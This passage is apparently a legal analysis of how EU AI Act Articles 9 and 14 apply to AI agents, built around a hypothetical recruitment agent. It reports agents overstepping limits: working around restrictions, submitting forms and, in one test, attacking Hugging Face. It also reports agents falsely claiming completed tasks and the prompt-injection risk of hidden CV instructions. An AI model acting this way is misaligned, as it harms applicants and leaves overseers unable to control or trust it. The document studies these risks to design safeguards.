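If the vendor built or recommended this connection, the retailer is using the agent as intended, and the false data is an ordinary risk of that use. Article 15(4) also applies, since it requires resilience to errors in the system's environment, especially those caused by interaction with people or other systems. If the retailer made the connection even though the instructions allow only approved sources, it is misusing the agent. If someone falsified the data to manipulate the ranking, Article 15(5) fits best.

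The reference to other AI systems in Article 3(13) confirms that the provider must consider connected software, but use that results from interaction with that software counts as misuse only when it falls outside the intended purpose. Honest errors that arrive through an approved connection remain within that purpose. The wrongly rejected applicants suffer the same harm whatever the reason for the false record, so a sensible vendor would assess the record's effect before its cause.

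Systems can also cause harm by interacting, even when nobody supplies false data. Gardhouse and colleagues cite research finding that pricing algorithms at German petrol stations had colluded to raise margins at drivers' expense. Similarly, if job applicants used their own agents to write CVs, those agents could learn which phrases a recruitment agent ranks highly. Applicants without such help would lose out, even though every system was doing its intended job. This risk would fall under point (a), read with the recital's mention of interaction between a system and its environment. It might appear only after release, but Article 72 requires post-market monitoring to cover interaction with other AI systems where relevant.

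### A step nobody asked for

The agent finds a gap in a CV and emails the applicant's current employer about it, which reveals that the applicant is looking for another job. Nobody told the agent to contact the employer, and the email did not result from an attack.

The agent's unrequested step is difficult to call misuse. Article 3(13) requires a use that results from human behaviour or interaction with other systems, and the agent's own choice is neither. Although the agent interacted with an email system, that system did not cause the decision. The better view is that the retailer used the agent for recruitment, as intended, and the agent caused harm while doing that work. The step therefore belongs under Article 9(2)(a), where the provider's duty to identify risks is clearest.

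Some critics doubt that a provider can foresee an agent's misuses. Faroldi (2026) argues in *Agentic AI and the Limits of Risk-Based Regulation* that traditional risk assessment needs a stable purpose, a bounded set of misuses, and harms whose probability and severity assessors can estimate. People can misuse a coffee machine in only a few ways, but an agent can combine actions in sequences that no developer anticipated, and its actions can change how likely or severe a harm is. *Mind The Gap* (2026) calls the Act's reliance on a static intended purpose and foreseeable misuse its "foundational flaw".

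Article 9 requires a provider to foresee risks, but not to predict the sequence of actions that leads to them. For example, the provider of a hiring agent knows that the agent can read applicants' personal data and send email, so it can foresee that the agent might send the data to the wrong person. It does not need to predict that a gap in a CV will prompt the message. The provider can therefore use the agent's tools and permissions as a starting list for identifying risks.

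This method works less well as the list grows. An office assistant that can run any program and visit any website has few limits from which to derive the possible harms. Faroldi makes a similar distinction and accepts that a reformulated risk assessment can work for agents in sufficiently closed settings, for instance by estimating how often an agent breaks defined rules. The recruitment agent comes fairly close to working in such a setting as long as it has only a few tools. Faroldi also recommends that the EU's AI Office commission a study of whether Article 9 can meaningfully apply to agents now on the market.

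### Does the Act leave malicious use to model providers?

Gardhouse and colleagues distinguish people who use agents to do harm from people who hijack someone else's agents. They argue that the Act addresses both mainly through the providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, who must assess risks such as a model helping with cyberattacks and must protect their models from theft. Providers of high-risk systems have more general duties on robustness, cybersecurity and risk management, while deployers have hardly any duties aimed at malicious use. This arrangement makes some sense, because the model's provider decides when to release new capabilities and who can use them.

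Gardhouse and Oueslati go further in their opinion article, writing that "only model providers must address such risks". The longer paper does not support this, since it acknowledges that the duty to assess foreseeable misuse in Article 9(2)(b) partly makes up for the limits of Article 15.

The provider's duty to foresee misuse is broad because Article 3(13) does not exclude deliberate or illegal conduct. A recruiter might, for example, tell the agent to mark down applicants with foreign names. This is malicious but easy to predict, and it threatens the rights that Article 9 protects. A provider that considered only honest mistakes would therefore have assessed the risks poorly.

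Whether the vendor must foresee more elaborate crimes is less certain. A fraudster might subscribe under a false company name, advertise jobs that do not exist and have the agent ask applicants for copies of their passports. Fake job advertisements are a familiar fraud, so this general kind of misuse is predictable. But the recital's phrase "readily predictable" suggests behaviour that one would expect around the particular product. The vendor may also argue that Article 9(3) excludes this risk, because checking customers' identities is a sales matter unrelated to the system's design or technical information. That defence would be weaker if the agent requested passports whenever a customer told it to, because the vendor can change that behaviour through the system's design.

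Still, the breadth of Article 3(13) does not answer the main complaint of Gardhouse and colleagues. They mention a group, probably backed by the Chinese state, that reportedly used agents based on Anthropic's Claude models for cyber-espionage. A coding agent suited to such work is normally not high-risk, so Article 9 does not require its provider to assess misuse, and the Act relies mainly on the model's provider instead. The recruitment agent's vendor does have a duty to consider malicious use, but the Act gives it little guidance on how much it must consider.

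The retailer, as deployer, must follow the vendor's instructions, but the Act does not expressly require it to anticipate new ways someone might hijack the agent. The retailer may therefore depend on the vendor's description of foreseeable misuse to learn about such attacks.

### What do published incidents make foreseeable?

In 2026, several reports described agents taking harmful or unauthorised steps that nobody had requested. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) covers cases in which Claude acted on real websites and systems. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. For example, Claude submitted a sensitive form when it should not have, and worked around restrictions on access to data. Anthropic considers the real-world effects minimal. The cases described in detail arose during ordinary work such as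 searching the web and filling in forms, and in most of them Claude found a way around an obstacle instead of stopping.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes a more serious incident in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which examined agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another began to communicate, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, despite recognising that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. Many of the agents had received tasks that a flaw in the test made impossible.

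The retailer can easily give its recruitment agent an impossible task too. If it asks for 60 interviews in a week with only 40 free slots (assumed figures), an agent that works around obstacles might cancel the managers' other appointments. That would be far less serious than attacking another company, but the agent would again be ignoring a limit to finish its task. In September, Anthropic had already identified "recklessness", a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task, as a recurring issue in earlier incidents.

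The security tests do not show how often a recruitment agent would behave this way. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 test runs by the UK's AI Security Institute, but the model's task was to break into a simulated network, with the usual cyber safeguards switched off. Anthropic's October cases are more relevant to the vendor because they arose in office-like tasks.

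A provider that has never seen its own agent do any of this would still find it difficult to call the risk unforeseeable, because Article 9(2)(a) covers "known" risks without specifying who must know them. If only the provider's actual knowledge counted, a company could reduce its duties by avoiding information about risks. It seems fairer to ask what the provider could have learned with reasonable effort, and to expect more effort where the possible harm is greater.

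Information about these incidents is easy to find. The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents has an entry, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), on earlier cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. The news site The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all major AI companies. Even a trade publication for search marketers covered the October cases, in Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026). Anthropic also publishes simulated failures, such as agents altering records, to warn developers and help them measure similar behaviour and build safeguards against it.

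There are good reasons not to treat every reported behaviour as foreseeable for every provider. Recital 65 refers to the characteristics and use of a particular system, whereas a report usually describes one model with certain tools. Anthropic also left out the names of the organisations involved and some details of each case, so an outsider may learn what happened but not the conditions that caused it. A small vendor that had to analyse every published failure might spend most of its time writing a very long risk file.

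The most workable position is probably that a report makes the general pattern it describes foreseeable to providers whose agents are similar in the relevant respects. A vendor that builds on Claude and lets its agent fill in web forms could hardly call the October behaviour unforeseeable. A vendor using another company's model would have a better argument, but still a weak one, because METR found incidents across the industry. A vendor whose agent cannot reach the web need only note the report. A specific technical flaw that no one has described may remain unforeseeable even when the general tendency to get around restrictions is well known.

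Risk management continues throughout the system's life, so a vendor that released its agent before October would still have to consider the report at its next review. Relevant public reports can arguably also enter the process through point (c), because Article 72 allows post-market monitoring to draw on sources other than deployers.

The vendor can also ask its model's supplier, since providers of general-purpose models must give those who build on them a "good understanding" of the model's capabilities and limitations. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the Act does not specify how detailed this must be, and that a supplier may offer only high-level caveats. The vendor may therefore learn more about a model's failures from a public incident report than from its supplier.

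This gives companies a reason not to investigate and publish their agents' failures, because doing so makes it harder to call the next failure unforeseeable. METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to investigate the most serious ones in depth. A standard based on what a provider could reasonably have discovered would support that aim, since a company could not escape its duties by choosing not to investigate.

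## How far must the provider reduce an agent's risks?

Once a provider knows what could go wrong with its agent, Article 9 requires it to reduce the risks until the residual risk (what remains after protective measures) "is judged to be acceptable". The article gives no figure for an acceptable risk. For an agent, much of the work is deciding which tools it gets and what it can do with them. Those decisions limit the damage when the underlying model makes a mistake or follows a stranger's instructions.

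### Which risks count

Article 9(3) limits Article 9 to risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. The Council of the EU proposed this limit, as Fraser and Bello y Villarino explained in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (2023). The Council also wanted Article 9 to cover only the risks "most likely to occur". The final text omits that restriction, so a provider cannot ignore a harm merely because it is rare.

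Most of what an agent does with its tools falls within Article 9(3). For example, whether the recruitment agent can email an applicant's current employer depends on the vendor's design. But if the retailer advertises its jobs only in wealthy districts, no change to the agent will bring in other applicants, and the vendor has no duty to solve that problem.

The underlying model is a harder case, because the vendor pays another company for access to it and usually cannot change it. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank's software and compliance teams to examine a recruitment system that uses an outside model without further training. They found that the system's provider may struggle to obtain the technical information it needs to show compliance. But choosing a model is part of designing a system, so a vendor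 that cannot make one model safe enough can try another or give the model less to do.

### Design first, then controls, then information

Article 9(5) requires the provider to reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible" before relying on controls, information or training, so a warning cannot replace a feasible design change. The provider must also consider the knowledge and experience it can expect of the deployer. For example, a sentence about prompt injection in the manual will do little to help a store manager who has never heard of it.

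Schuett, in *Risk Management in the Artificial Intelligence Act*, an early reading of the draft law, illustrated the sequence with a language model that produces toxic text. The provider would first adjust the model through further training, then add a filter, then inform users. An agent's provider has to apply the same sequence to actions. Suppose the hazard is that the recruitment agent sends personal data to the wrong person or rejects people wrongly by email:

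| Measure | In the recruitment agent | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a tool | The agent drafts emails but cannot send them | A recruiter sends a bad draft without reading it |
| Restrict permissions | The agent can open only the application it is working on | The email contains false statements about that applicant |
| Limit recipients or amounts | Emails go only to the address on the application, at most 100 a day (an assumed limit) | Up to 100 people a day receive a wrong rejection |
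| Warn the deployer | The instructions explain that hidden text can affect a ranking | Recruiters forget the warning or never read it |

Article 9(5) is most sensibly read as requiring the vendor to reduce risk as far as it can in an agent that still does its job. Article 8(1), reproduced in Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems*, requires compliance "taking into account" the system's intended purpose, and Article 9(4) mentions an "appropriate balance" between measures. Taken literally, Article 9(5) would make the vendor remove one tool after another until the agent could do nothing, because removing a tool is always technically feasible. The vendor can defend the email tool because it sells the agent to send rejections, but it would find a general web browser much harder to defend.

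Limits on amounts matter because people can persuade an agent to make bad deals. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran an office vending machine. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. A later version at the *Wall Street Journal* lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. Payment software that enforced a minimum price would have prevented the below-cost sales, however persuasive the customers were.

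The residual risk must be acceptable for each hazard and for the system as a whole. The second condition is important for agents because abilities that are harmless separately can be dangerous in combination. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing agents, lists this problem among the common residual risks. For example, reading applications and sending email are both legitimate functions of the recruitment agent, but together they could let an applicant hide an instruction in a CV that makes the agent email them hundreds of other people's details. Allowing the agent to email only applicants would not prevent this, since the recipient is an applicant. The vendor would also have to restrict what the agent can read.

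### Why enforce permissions outside the model?

In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini and colleagues argue that an instruction in the system prompt (the agent's standing instructions) is not a security control. The vendor could tell the agent there never to email anyone except the applicant concerned, but prompt injection, jailbreaking (wording that gets a model to ignore its safeguards) or unexpected behaviour could still lead the model to disobey.

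They want providers to enforce the restriction in the interface through which the model uses other software. In their example, an agent that summarises emails needs to read the inbox but not to send or delete anything, so the interface should offer it only the reading function. The recruitment agent's mail service could likewise reject any address not on the open application. The message would then not go out even if an attacker completely deceived the model.

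Nannini and colleagues also recommend giving the agent credentials only for the action it is about to take, and reducing its permissions when it handles material from an untrusted source. A CV comes from an untrusted source, so the vendor could cut off the agent's access to email and calendars while it reads one, and restore the access once the ranking is complete.

This advice rests on the cybersecurity rule in Article 15, but it suits Article 9(5) just as well. Neither article mentions permissions, but a vendor that relied on a prompt alone could hardly show that it had reduced the risk as far as technically feasible, since ordinary access controls would reduce it further at little cost.

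The evidence they cite supports the approach but also shows its limits. In tests by Shapira and colleagues, agents with email, memory and access to a computer's command line obeyed people who were not their owners and carried out destructive actions. External restrictions could have blocked many of these actions. But a survey by Kim and colleagues found that existing defences do not stop an agent from doing harm with permissions it legitimately has. The recruitment agent, for example, has permission to rank applicants, and access controls cannot detect whether its ranking has been corrupted.

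### Must the provider retrain the model?

According to Recital 65, measures against foreseeable misuse "should not require specific additional training for the high-risk AI system", but providers are encouraged to consider such training where it is necessary and appropriate. "Training" here means training the software. Article 9(5) separately covers training for the deployer's staff.

This helps a vendor that cannot retrain the model it rents, but the recital refers only to misuse. Hidden instructions in CVs and biased rankings of genuine applications can arise even when the agent is used as intended. If nothing else reduces those risks, the vendor may need a differently trained model. The recital also does not excuse the vendor from other measures against misuse. For example, the vendor need not train the model to refuse to rank existing staff, but it can still allow uploads only through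 the careers page.

This division is reasonable for agents. A model that has learned to refuse a request may still occasionally comply, but it cannot carry out the request if the interface lacks the necessary function.

### Testing against thresholds set in advance

Under Article 9(6), the provider must test the system to find the most suitable risk management measures. The tests must ensure that the system performs consistently for its intended purpose and meets the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems. Article 9(8) also requires tests during development where appropriate. The provider must set its "probabilistic thresholds" before testing, so it cannot choose a pass mark after seeing the results.

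The vendor might decide, for instance, that no more than 3% of hidden instructions may change a ranking. If it tests 100 CVs with hidden instructions and none changes the ranking, it can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3%. Showing a rate below 0.1% with the same confidence would take about 3,000 tests with no changed rankings.

These calculations assume that the test CVs resemble those real applicants will send, which is doubtful. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* notes that safeguards trained on past attacks may not detect new ones. Performance also depends on the setting. The improved vending-machine agent had done substantially better in Anthropic's own offices before it lost money at the newspaper. Article 9(7) allows real-world testing under the rules in Article 60, and a trial with one retailer could reveal problems that the vendor's own staff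 would never cause. A result also applies only to the version tested, and an agent's behaviour can drift after release.

Faroldi's objection that agents can combine actions in unforeseen ways also applies to testing. No set of tests could cover everything a general agent might do, and passing them would be weak evidence of how the agent would behave in untested situations.

The provider can narrow what the agent is able to do until tests cover most of it. It can then measure risk as Faroldi proposes for closed settings, by adding up the possible rule violations, each weighted by its probability. It could also weight each violation by its severity, since the Act's definition of risk includes severity. For the recruitment agent, the rules might be that it emails only applicants, changes only interview slots and opens one application at a time. If other software enforces these rules, violations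 should be very rare, and the provider can spend most of its testing on how the agent ranks applicants.

Restricting an agent makes it less flexible. A general office assistant that can browse the web and run any program would lose much of what customers pay for. A vendor that wanted to offer such an assistant for recruitment could build a restricted mode with only the tools that recruitment needs. If it refused to restrict the assistant at all, it would have great difficulty showing that the tests required by Article 9 were meaningful.

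### A worked example

Suppose that 1% of the retailer's 2,000 monthly applications contain hidden instructions, and that the instructions change the ranking in 30% of those cases. All figures in this example are assumptions.

2,000 × 0.01 × 0.30 = 6 corrupted rankings a month

The vendor then adds safeguards that cut the success rate to 3%.

2,000 × 0.01 × 0.03 = 0.6 corrupted rankings a month

That is about seven a year instead of 72. With 20 such CVs a month, at least one would succeed in slightly under half of months.

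The number of corrupted rankings also depends on applicants' behaviour, which the vendor does not control. If a popular video taught people the trick and the share of manipulated CVs rose from 1% to 10%, the retailer would again get six corrupted rankings a month, even though the safeguards worked as well as before. A provider therefore has to revisit the calculation after release.

Severity matters as much as frequency. If the same hidden instruction could also make the agent send out other applicants' data, 0.6 successful attacks a month would be a far more serious risk.

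Safeguards can also do harm. If the vendor's filter wrongly flagged 1% of the 1,980 honest applications, it would affect about 20 people a month to prevent 5.4 corrupted rankings. That might be worthwhile if a recruiter looked at each flagged CV, but probably not if the agent rejected them automatically.

Article 9(9) also requires the provider to consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 and, as appropriate, other vulnerable groups. Shops often hire 16- and 17-year-olds for weekend work, and an agent that scores long experience highly could rank them low for jobs that need no experience. A filter that flags all invisible text to prevent cheating might catch documents prepared for screen readers, which can contain image descriptions that sighted readers do not see. Blind applicants could then suffer much of the harm from the filter's errors. The vendor would miss this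 if it checked only the total number of errors.

### When is the remaining risk acceptable?

The European Commission's current text of Article 9 sets no numerical limit, so the vendor cannot look up whether 0.6 corrupted rankings a month is low enough. The article also doesn't specify who decides, but the provider has to judge first because it runs the risk management process. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) notes that lawmakers assessed risk only in the abstract when they defined the Act's categories, which leaves providers to assess and quantify the risks of their own systems. Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) reports that the Commission will add guidelines on the high-risk obligations, and a European standard on risk management is in preparation. Both may help providers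 make this judgement.

Schuett described the process in the draft law as a loop in which the provider assesses the risk, takes measures and assesses it again. If the provider could not reduce the risk to an acceptable level, it had to stop the project. Schuett proposed deciding what is acceptable by weighing risks against benefits, but argued that a provider cannot simply apply its own appetite for risk because the law protects health, safety and fundamental rights. He conceded that the draft gave no guidance on questions such as how fair a system must be. The final text changed some of the wording but still gives no such guidance.

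Safety engineers often reduce a risk until it is **as low as reasonably practicable**, meaning that the burden of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Teichmann reads Article 9(5) this way in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*. Without such a limit, the duty would be unmanageable, since a provider can always add one more safeguard. The reading also fits the references to "appropriate" measures and to risks that the provider can "reasonably" reduce.

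The drafting history is less clear. The Commission's proposal required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible", a phrase from the EU's rules on medical devices. Fraser and Bello y Villarino recount that the Commission had interpreted the phrase there as ruling out economic considerations. The bodies that certify devices then complained that nobody knew when to stop reducing risks, and some consultants told manufacturers to keep their cost calculations in a separate document. Parliament wanted the AI Act to refer to risks "reasonably judged to be acceptable" and wanted measures weighed against a system's benefits. The final Article 9(5) includes Parliament's phrase "technically feasible" but neither of these changes. Lawmakers dropped the strictest wording but did not clearly endorse comparing costs with benefits.

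Article 8(1) also requires providers to take account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art", and Recital 65 says they should choose their measures in light of it. A provider could argue that its residual risk is acceptable because it has followed good practice. Fraser and Bello y Villarino find the term so vague that it is circular, and note that for medical devices it seems to mean something like current good practice in industry. That is a weak standard for agents if most vendors give them more permissions than they need. A provider can use the state of the art to identify measures it should at least have considered, but meeting that standard cannot make the remaining risk acceptable, because an agent may be too dangerous to sell even with the best available safeguards.

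**A stricter standard for fundamental rights.** Pavlidis, a legal scholar, argues that fundamental rights serve in the Act as legal thresholds, not only as goals. Smuha (2021), in *How the EU can achieve legally trustworthy AI*, criticised the original proposal for not reflecting that any interference with these rights must be necessary and proportionate. On this view, the vendor could not excuse a known disadvantage for women or disabled applicants by showing that a fairer agent would cost more.

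Providers will find this standard hard to apply. StandICT.eu, a European project on technical standards, observes that methods for defining acceptable risk are plentiful for health and safety but lacking for fundamental rights. Rotolo, Ferrigno and colleagues (2025) propose a qualitative assessment that uses proportionality analysis to resolve conflicts between rights. This could help the vendor explain why it chose one safeguard over another, but it would not produce a threshold to test against.

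Combining the three readings is easier than choosing one. Providers can treat good practice as the minimum and compare costs and benefits to decide when to stop adding safeguards against ordinary errors. Discrimination needs the stricter standard, because a risk file under Article 9 cannot legalise conduct that equality law forbids. That standard does not require zero risk, since every selection method, including human selection, produces some errors.

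Under this combined approach, the vendor would have to consider what the next safeguard would cost, even if its 0.6 corrupted rankings were already a small number. Converting each CV into an image and reading only the visible text would remove white-on-white instructions fairly cheaply, so the vendor should probably do it or have a good reason not to. The vendor would also have to check whether the conversion misreads some groups' documents more often than others'. If so, a fall in corrupted rankings would not be enough to justify the conversion.

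## What does Article 14 require of a system that acts on its own?

Almost any agent still poses some risk after its provider has complied with Article 9. Article 14 therefore requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them while they are running. This is harder for an agent than for software that only gives advice, because the agent may have acted before anyone looks. The article does not specify how often a person has to approve what the agent does.

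### Effective oversight, in proportion to the risk

Article 14(1), in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires the system to be designed, with suitable interface tools, so that people can oversee it "effectively" during use. The provider has to make oversight possible, and the deployer has to assign people to do it. If a vendor gives a retailer's recruiters a screen showing every pending rejection and they never open it, the retailer is probably at fault.

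It is difficult to test whether human oversight is effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that assessors can check documentation, cybersecurity and accuracy against standards and thresholds, but that these traditional methods do not easily work for human oversight. For example, an assessor can use a checklist to confirm that a recruitment agent has a stop button, but has to watch recruiters use the agent to learn whether they would press it in time.

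Article 14(2) requires oversight to aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, in both intended use and foreseeable misuse. Oversight must therefore also cover the case of the store manager who uploads staff files for ranking, and the vendor might have the system alert the head of recruitment when this happens.

The paragraph emphasises risks that remain after the provider has met the other requirements, so oversight is a last safeguard and not a good reason to omit an earlier one. In a podcast summarised by Leiden University (2026), Melanie Fink, who wrote a commentary on Article 14, warns against relaxing other safeguards because a person is involved. Fink thinks people are not very good at double-checking algorithms but can give those affected a chance to be heard. For the retailer, this could mean a recruiter who answers rejected applicants and can reopen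 their applications.

Article 14(3) requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. An agent that sends rejections therefore needs stronger measures than one that only drafts them. The provider can build measures into the system where technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to implement, or both. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that Article 26 clearly obliges deployers to set up complex oversight mechanisms, even if the provider's instructions call for them. If they are right, the provider has good reason to build in as many measures as it can.

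The EU's explanation of Article 14, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Recital 73*, also supports built-in measures. Where appropriate, the system should have operational constraints that it cannot override and should respond to its human operator. An instruction in the prompt to wait for approval is not such a constraint. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law*, a model might evade oversight despite its instructions because its training text may contain many examples of people and organisations doing so, or because reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards, may have rewarded it for getting past a check. The vendor can instead make the mail service block any rejection that a recruiter has not approved, so that oversight does not depend on the model following its instructions.

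### The five abilities in Article 14(4)

Article 14(4) requires that the system enable its overseers to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate". The wording suits a person reviewing a single result, such as a score or a diagnosis, and needs some interpretation to apply to an agent.

Under point (a), overseers must understand what the system can and cannot do, and be able to notice when it malfunctions. A recruiter should know, for example, whether the agent can read scanned certificates and whether it can cancel other people's appointments. The overseer also needs information that doesn't come from the agent, because some agents in the tests by Shapira and colleagues mentioned earlier reported completing tasks when the state of the system showed otherwise. The vendor should therefore count rejection emails on the mail server. At 1,900 rejections a month, the figure assumed earlier,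 a recruiter would expect about 90 on a working day and could see that something was wrong if the count reached 400.

Under point (b), overseers must be able to remain aware of automation bias (the tendency to over-rely on a system's output), especially when the system informs decisions that people make. With an agent that acts by itself, over-reliance may mean that nobody checks what it does. The EDPS (2025), the EU's data protection supervisor, warns that deployers may rely too heavily on a system because they wrongly assume that human operators will catch every anomaly.

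Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), proposes a "forced error" mode in its guide to Article 14. The system deliberately produces some wrong outputs, and the deployer checks whether its staff notice. For instance, the vendor could have the agent rank an excellent application last. AESIA would allow this only in a test environment, because a planted error in live use could cause a real one.

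Under point (c), overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly. An agent's output is often a chain of actions, and an overseer may need to know the first to understand the last. Suppose the recruitment agent misreads a forklift licence as expired, lowers the applicant's score, gives the last interview to someone else and sends a rejection. The email looks ordinary, and every step after the misreading follows logically from that mistake. A recruiter could find the mistake only with a record that connects the rejection to the licence.

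The law firm Bristows recommends a step-by-step trail that also explains why the agent chose one tool over another. It cautions that an agent's written reasoning may not reflect what drove its behaviour. AESIA suggests counterfactual explanations, which show what would have changed the result. The vendor could rerun the application with a valid licence and see whether the ranking changes, which would be better evidence than the agent's own account.

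Point (d) covers the power not to use the system in a particular situation, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. A recruiter can correct a ranking and cancel most interviews, but overriding a rejection does little once the email has gone out. A second email can withdraw the rejection, but the applicant may have taken another job by then.

Letting a recruiter disregard the agent's ranking only afterwards does not meet the aim in Article 14(2), because the recruiter could do nothing about the harm that matters most to the applicant. This holds even though the "or" in point (d) can be read to make that ability enough. The vendor could instead hold each rejection for two working days so that a recruiter can cancel it, or require approval before it goes out. The delay creates less work than approval, but the rejection still goes out if nobody looks at it during those two days.

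Point (e) requires a way to intervene in the system's operation or to halt it "in a safe state", through a stop button or a similar procedure. An agent that stops abruptly may leave tasks unfinished. Suppose a recruiter stops the agent when 80 rejection emails are waiting to go out, 12 applicants have chosen interview times that the agent has not yet confirmed, and the agent has ranked half the applications for a new store. A safe halt would hold the rejection emails, keep the 12 slots reserved and mark the ranking as incomplete, so that nobody mistakes the top of a partial list for the best candidates. It would also cut off the agent's access to email and calendars, and cancel any tasks the agent had scheduled for later or passed to other agents.

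Article 14 does not define a safe state, so the vendor has to work one out for each tool. AESIA recommends a mechanism for immediate deactivation and a business continuity plan for restoring the process. In the example, the plan might be for recruiters to phone the 12 applicants. Stopping immediately can conflict with stopping safely, because an agent that has moved only one of two appointments may need a few more seconds to avoid a double booking. Point (e) gives priority to safety here, provided that the agent cannot use those seconds for anything else.

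An overseer can also intervene without stopping the whole system. *AI Agents Under EU Law* proposes holding only the actions that depend on a disputed one and rechecking them before they run. If a recruiter questioned one applicant's score, the agent could keep booking interviews for other stores but could not fill the last slot at the store where that person applied.

### Two people for biometric identification

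Article 14(5) adds a rule for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance by features such as their faces. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. If a stadium used an agent to find banned fans on camera, and other laws allowed this, the agent could flag a face but would have to wait for both people to confirm the match before locking the turnstile.

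To limit the burden, Recital 73 allows the system's operator to be one of the two people, and it may be enough for the logs to record their separate checks. The two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

### Must a person approve every action?

Article 14(5), which covers biometric identification, is the only paragraph that forbids action until people have confirmed the system's output. Lawmakers' choice to write this requirement only for that use suggests that they did not intend a general rule of prior approval. *AI Agents Under EU Law* reaches the same conclusion from the words "appropriate and proportionate". It argues that for other uses, the form of oversight depends on the residual risk that the provider finds under Article 9.

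Requiring a person to approve every action would also be impractical. Suppose the recruitment agent takes 12 steps per application, such as opening a file or checking a calendar, and a recruiter needs ten seconds to approve each one. At 2,000 applications a month, the recruiter would spend about 67 hours a month on 24,000 approvals. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* describes such an arrangement as meeting the letter of Article 14 while defeating its purpose. It is doubtful that it meets even the letter, because Article 14(1) requires effective oversight, which someone approving a step every ten seconds can hardly provide.

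**Evidence for each action.** A more moderate proposal appeared on Futurium, a discussion platform hosted by the European Commission. Sirkkavaara (2026), in *Article 14 at runtime*, argues that checking a model before release is not enough for an agent, because harm can come from a sequence of harmless-looking actions. For example, an agent that reads data, exports it and then deletes it may be stealing it. Sirkkavaara, who develops a tool for this kind of control, wants software to permit each consequential action, deny it or send it to a person, and to record the reason. The software should also show how uncertain its risk estimate is, since a score of 0.4 with a range of 0.15 to 0.85 calls for more caution than one with a range of 0.35 to 0.45.

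Under this proposal, a person would never review most actions. Sirkkavaara compares it to a bank that scores every transaction and has staff review a small fraction. In a reply, Remy Wehrung objects that the first question should be why anyone gave the agent permission to read, export and delete data. Wehrung also fears a system of permanent prior authorisation. By the end of the exchange, the two largely agree that oversight needs both justified permissions and evidence of what the agent did with them.

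The wording of Article 14 partly supports Sirkkavaara. Point (d) refers to "any particular situation", so monthly averages are not enough if a recruiter cannot find and correct an individual case. But Article 14 does not require a recorded decision for each action, and the duty it creates falls on providers, although Sirkkavaara's post places it on deployers. A vendor could treat a log as sufficient for low-risk steps and score only the steps that might hurt someone.

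**Approval gates.** An approval gate is a point at which the agent must wait for a person's consent. *AI Agents Under EU Law* considers review after the fact insufficient for irreversible actions, such as emails to third parties, if the irreversibility leaves an unacceptable risk. The advice in AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents* is to require approval for any action that could affect someone's rights, money, employment or access to a service. Bristows proposes tiers based on how risky and reversible an action is. Applied to the recruitment agent, they might look like this:

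| Action | Can the retailer undo it? | Possible control |
|---|---|---|
| Open an application | Nothing to undo | Automatic, with a log |
| Rank applicants | Yes, until someone acts on the ranking | Automatic, with regular checks by a recruiter |
| Move an existing interview | Usually | A store manager approves |
| Send a rejection | No | A recruiter approves before it goes out |
| Delete an application | Perhaps not | Blocked |

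Gates fit the wording of Article 14 well because they place human attention where the risk is greatest. But reviewing all 1,900 rejections at five minutes each would take the 158 hours a month calculated earlier. *AI Agents Under EU Law* suggests setting the level of oversight case by case, with more scrutiny when a score is close to the decision threshold. If 300 of the rejected applicants scored near the threshold (an assumed figure), reviewing only those rejections would take 25 hours a month.

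Some of the worst errors, however, may lie far from the cut-off. A hidden instruction that downgrades rivals, or a consistent bias against people with foreign qualifications, could put good applicants at the bottom of the list and make those rankings look certain. The vendor could add a random sample of the other 1,600 rejections to the review. This would help the retailer discover the problem, but most of the people affected would still be rejected.

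A data protection rule of thumb supports stricter gates. *AI Agents Under EU Law* reports that Spain's data protection authority, a different body from AESIA, advises against letting an agent combine three things without human oversight: handling untrusted input, accessing sensitive data and taking autonomous action that affects people. The recruitment agent does all three, since it reads strangers' CVs, holds personal data that may include health details, and sends rejections. The General Data Protection Regulation also restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing, so the retailer may need a person to decide on rejections whatever Article 14 requires.

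A person asked to approve an agent's action needs enough information to judge it. In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, the control software pauses the agent and shows the responsible person the relevant earlier steps as well as the proposed action. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, another Futurium contribution, proposes checking whether an organisation could show months later what a reviewer saw and which version of the model made the recommendation. A screen with only an applicant's name and an approval button would not meet that standard.

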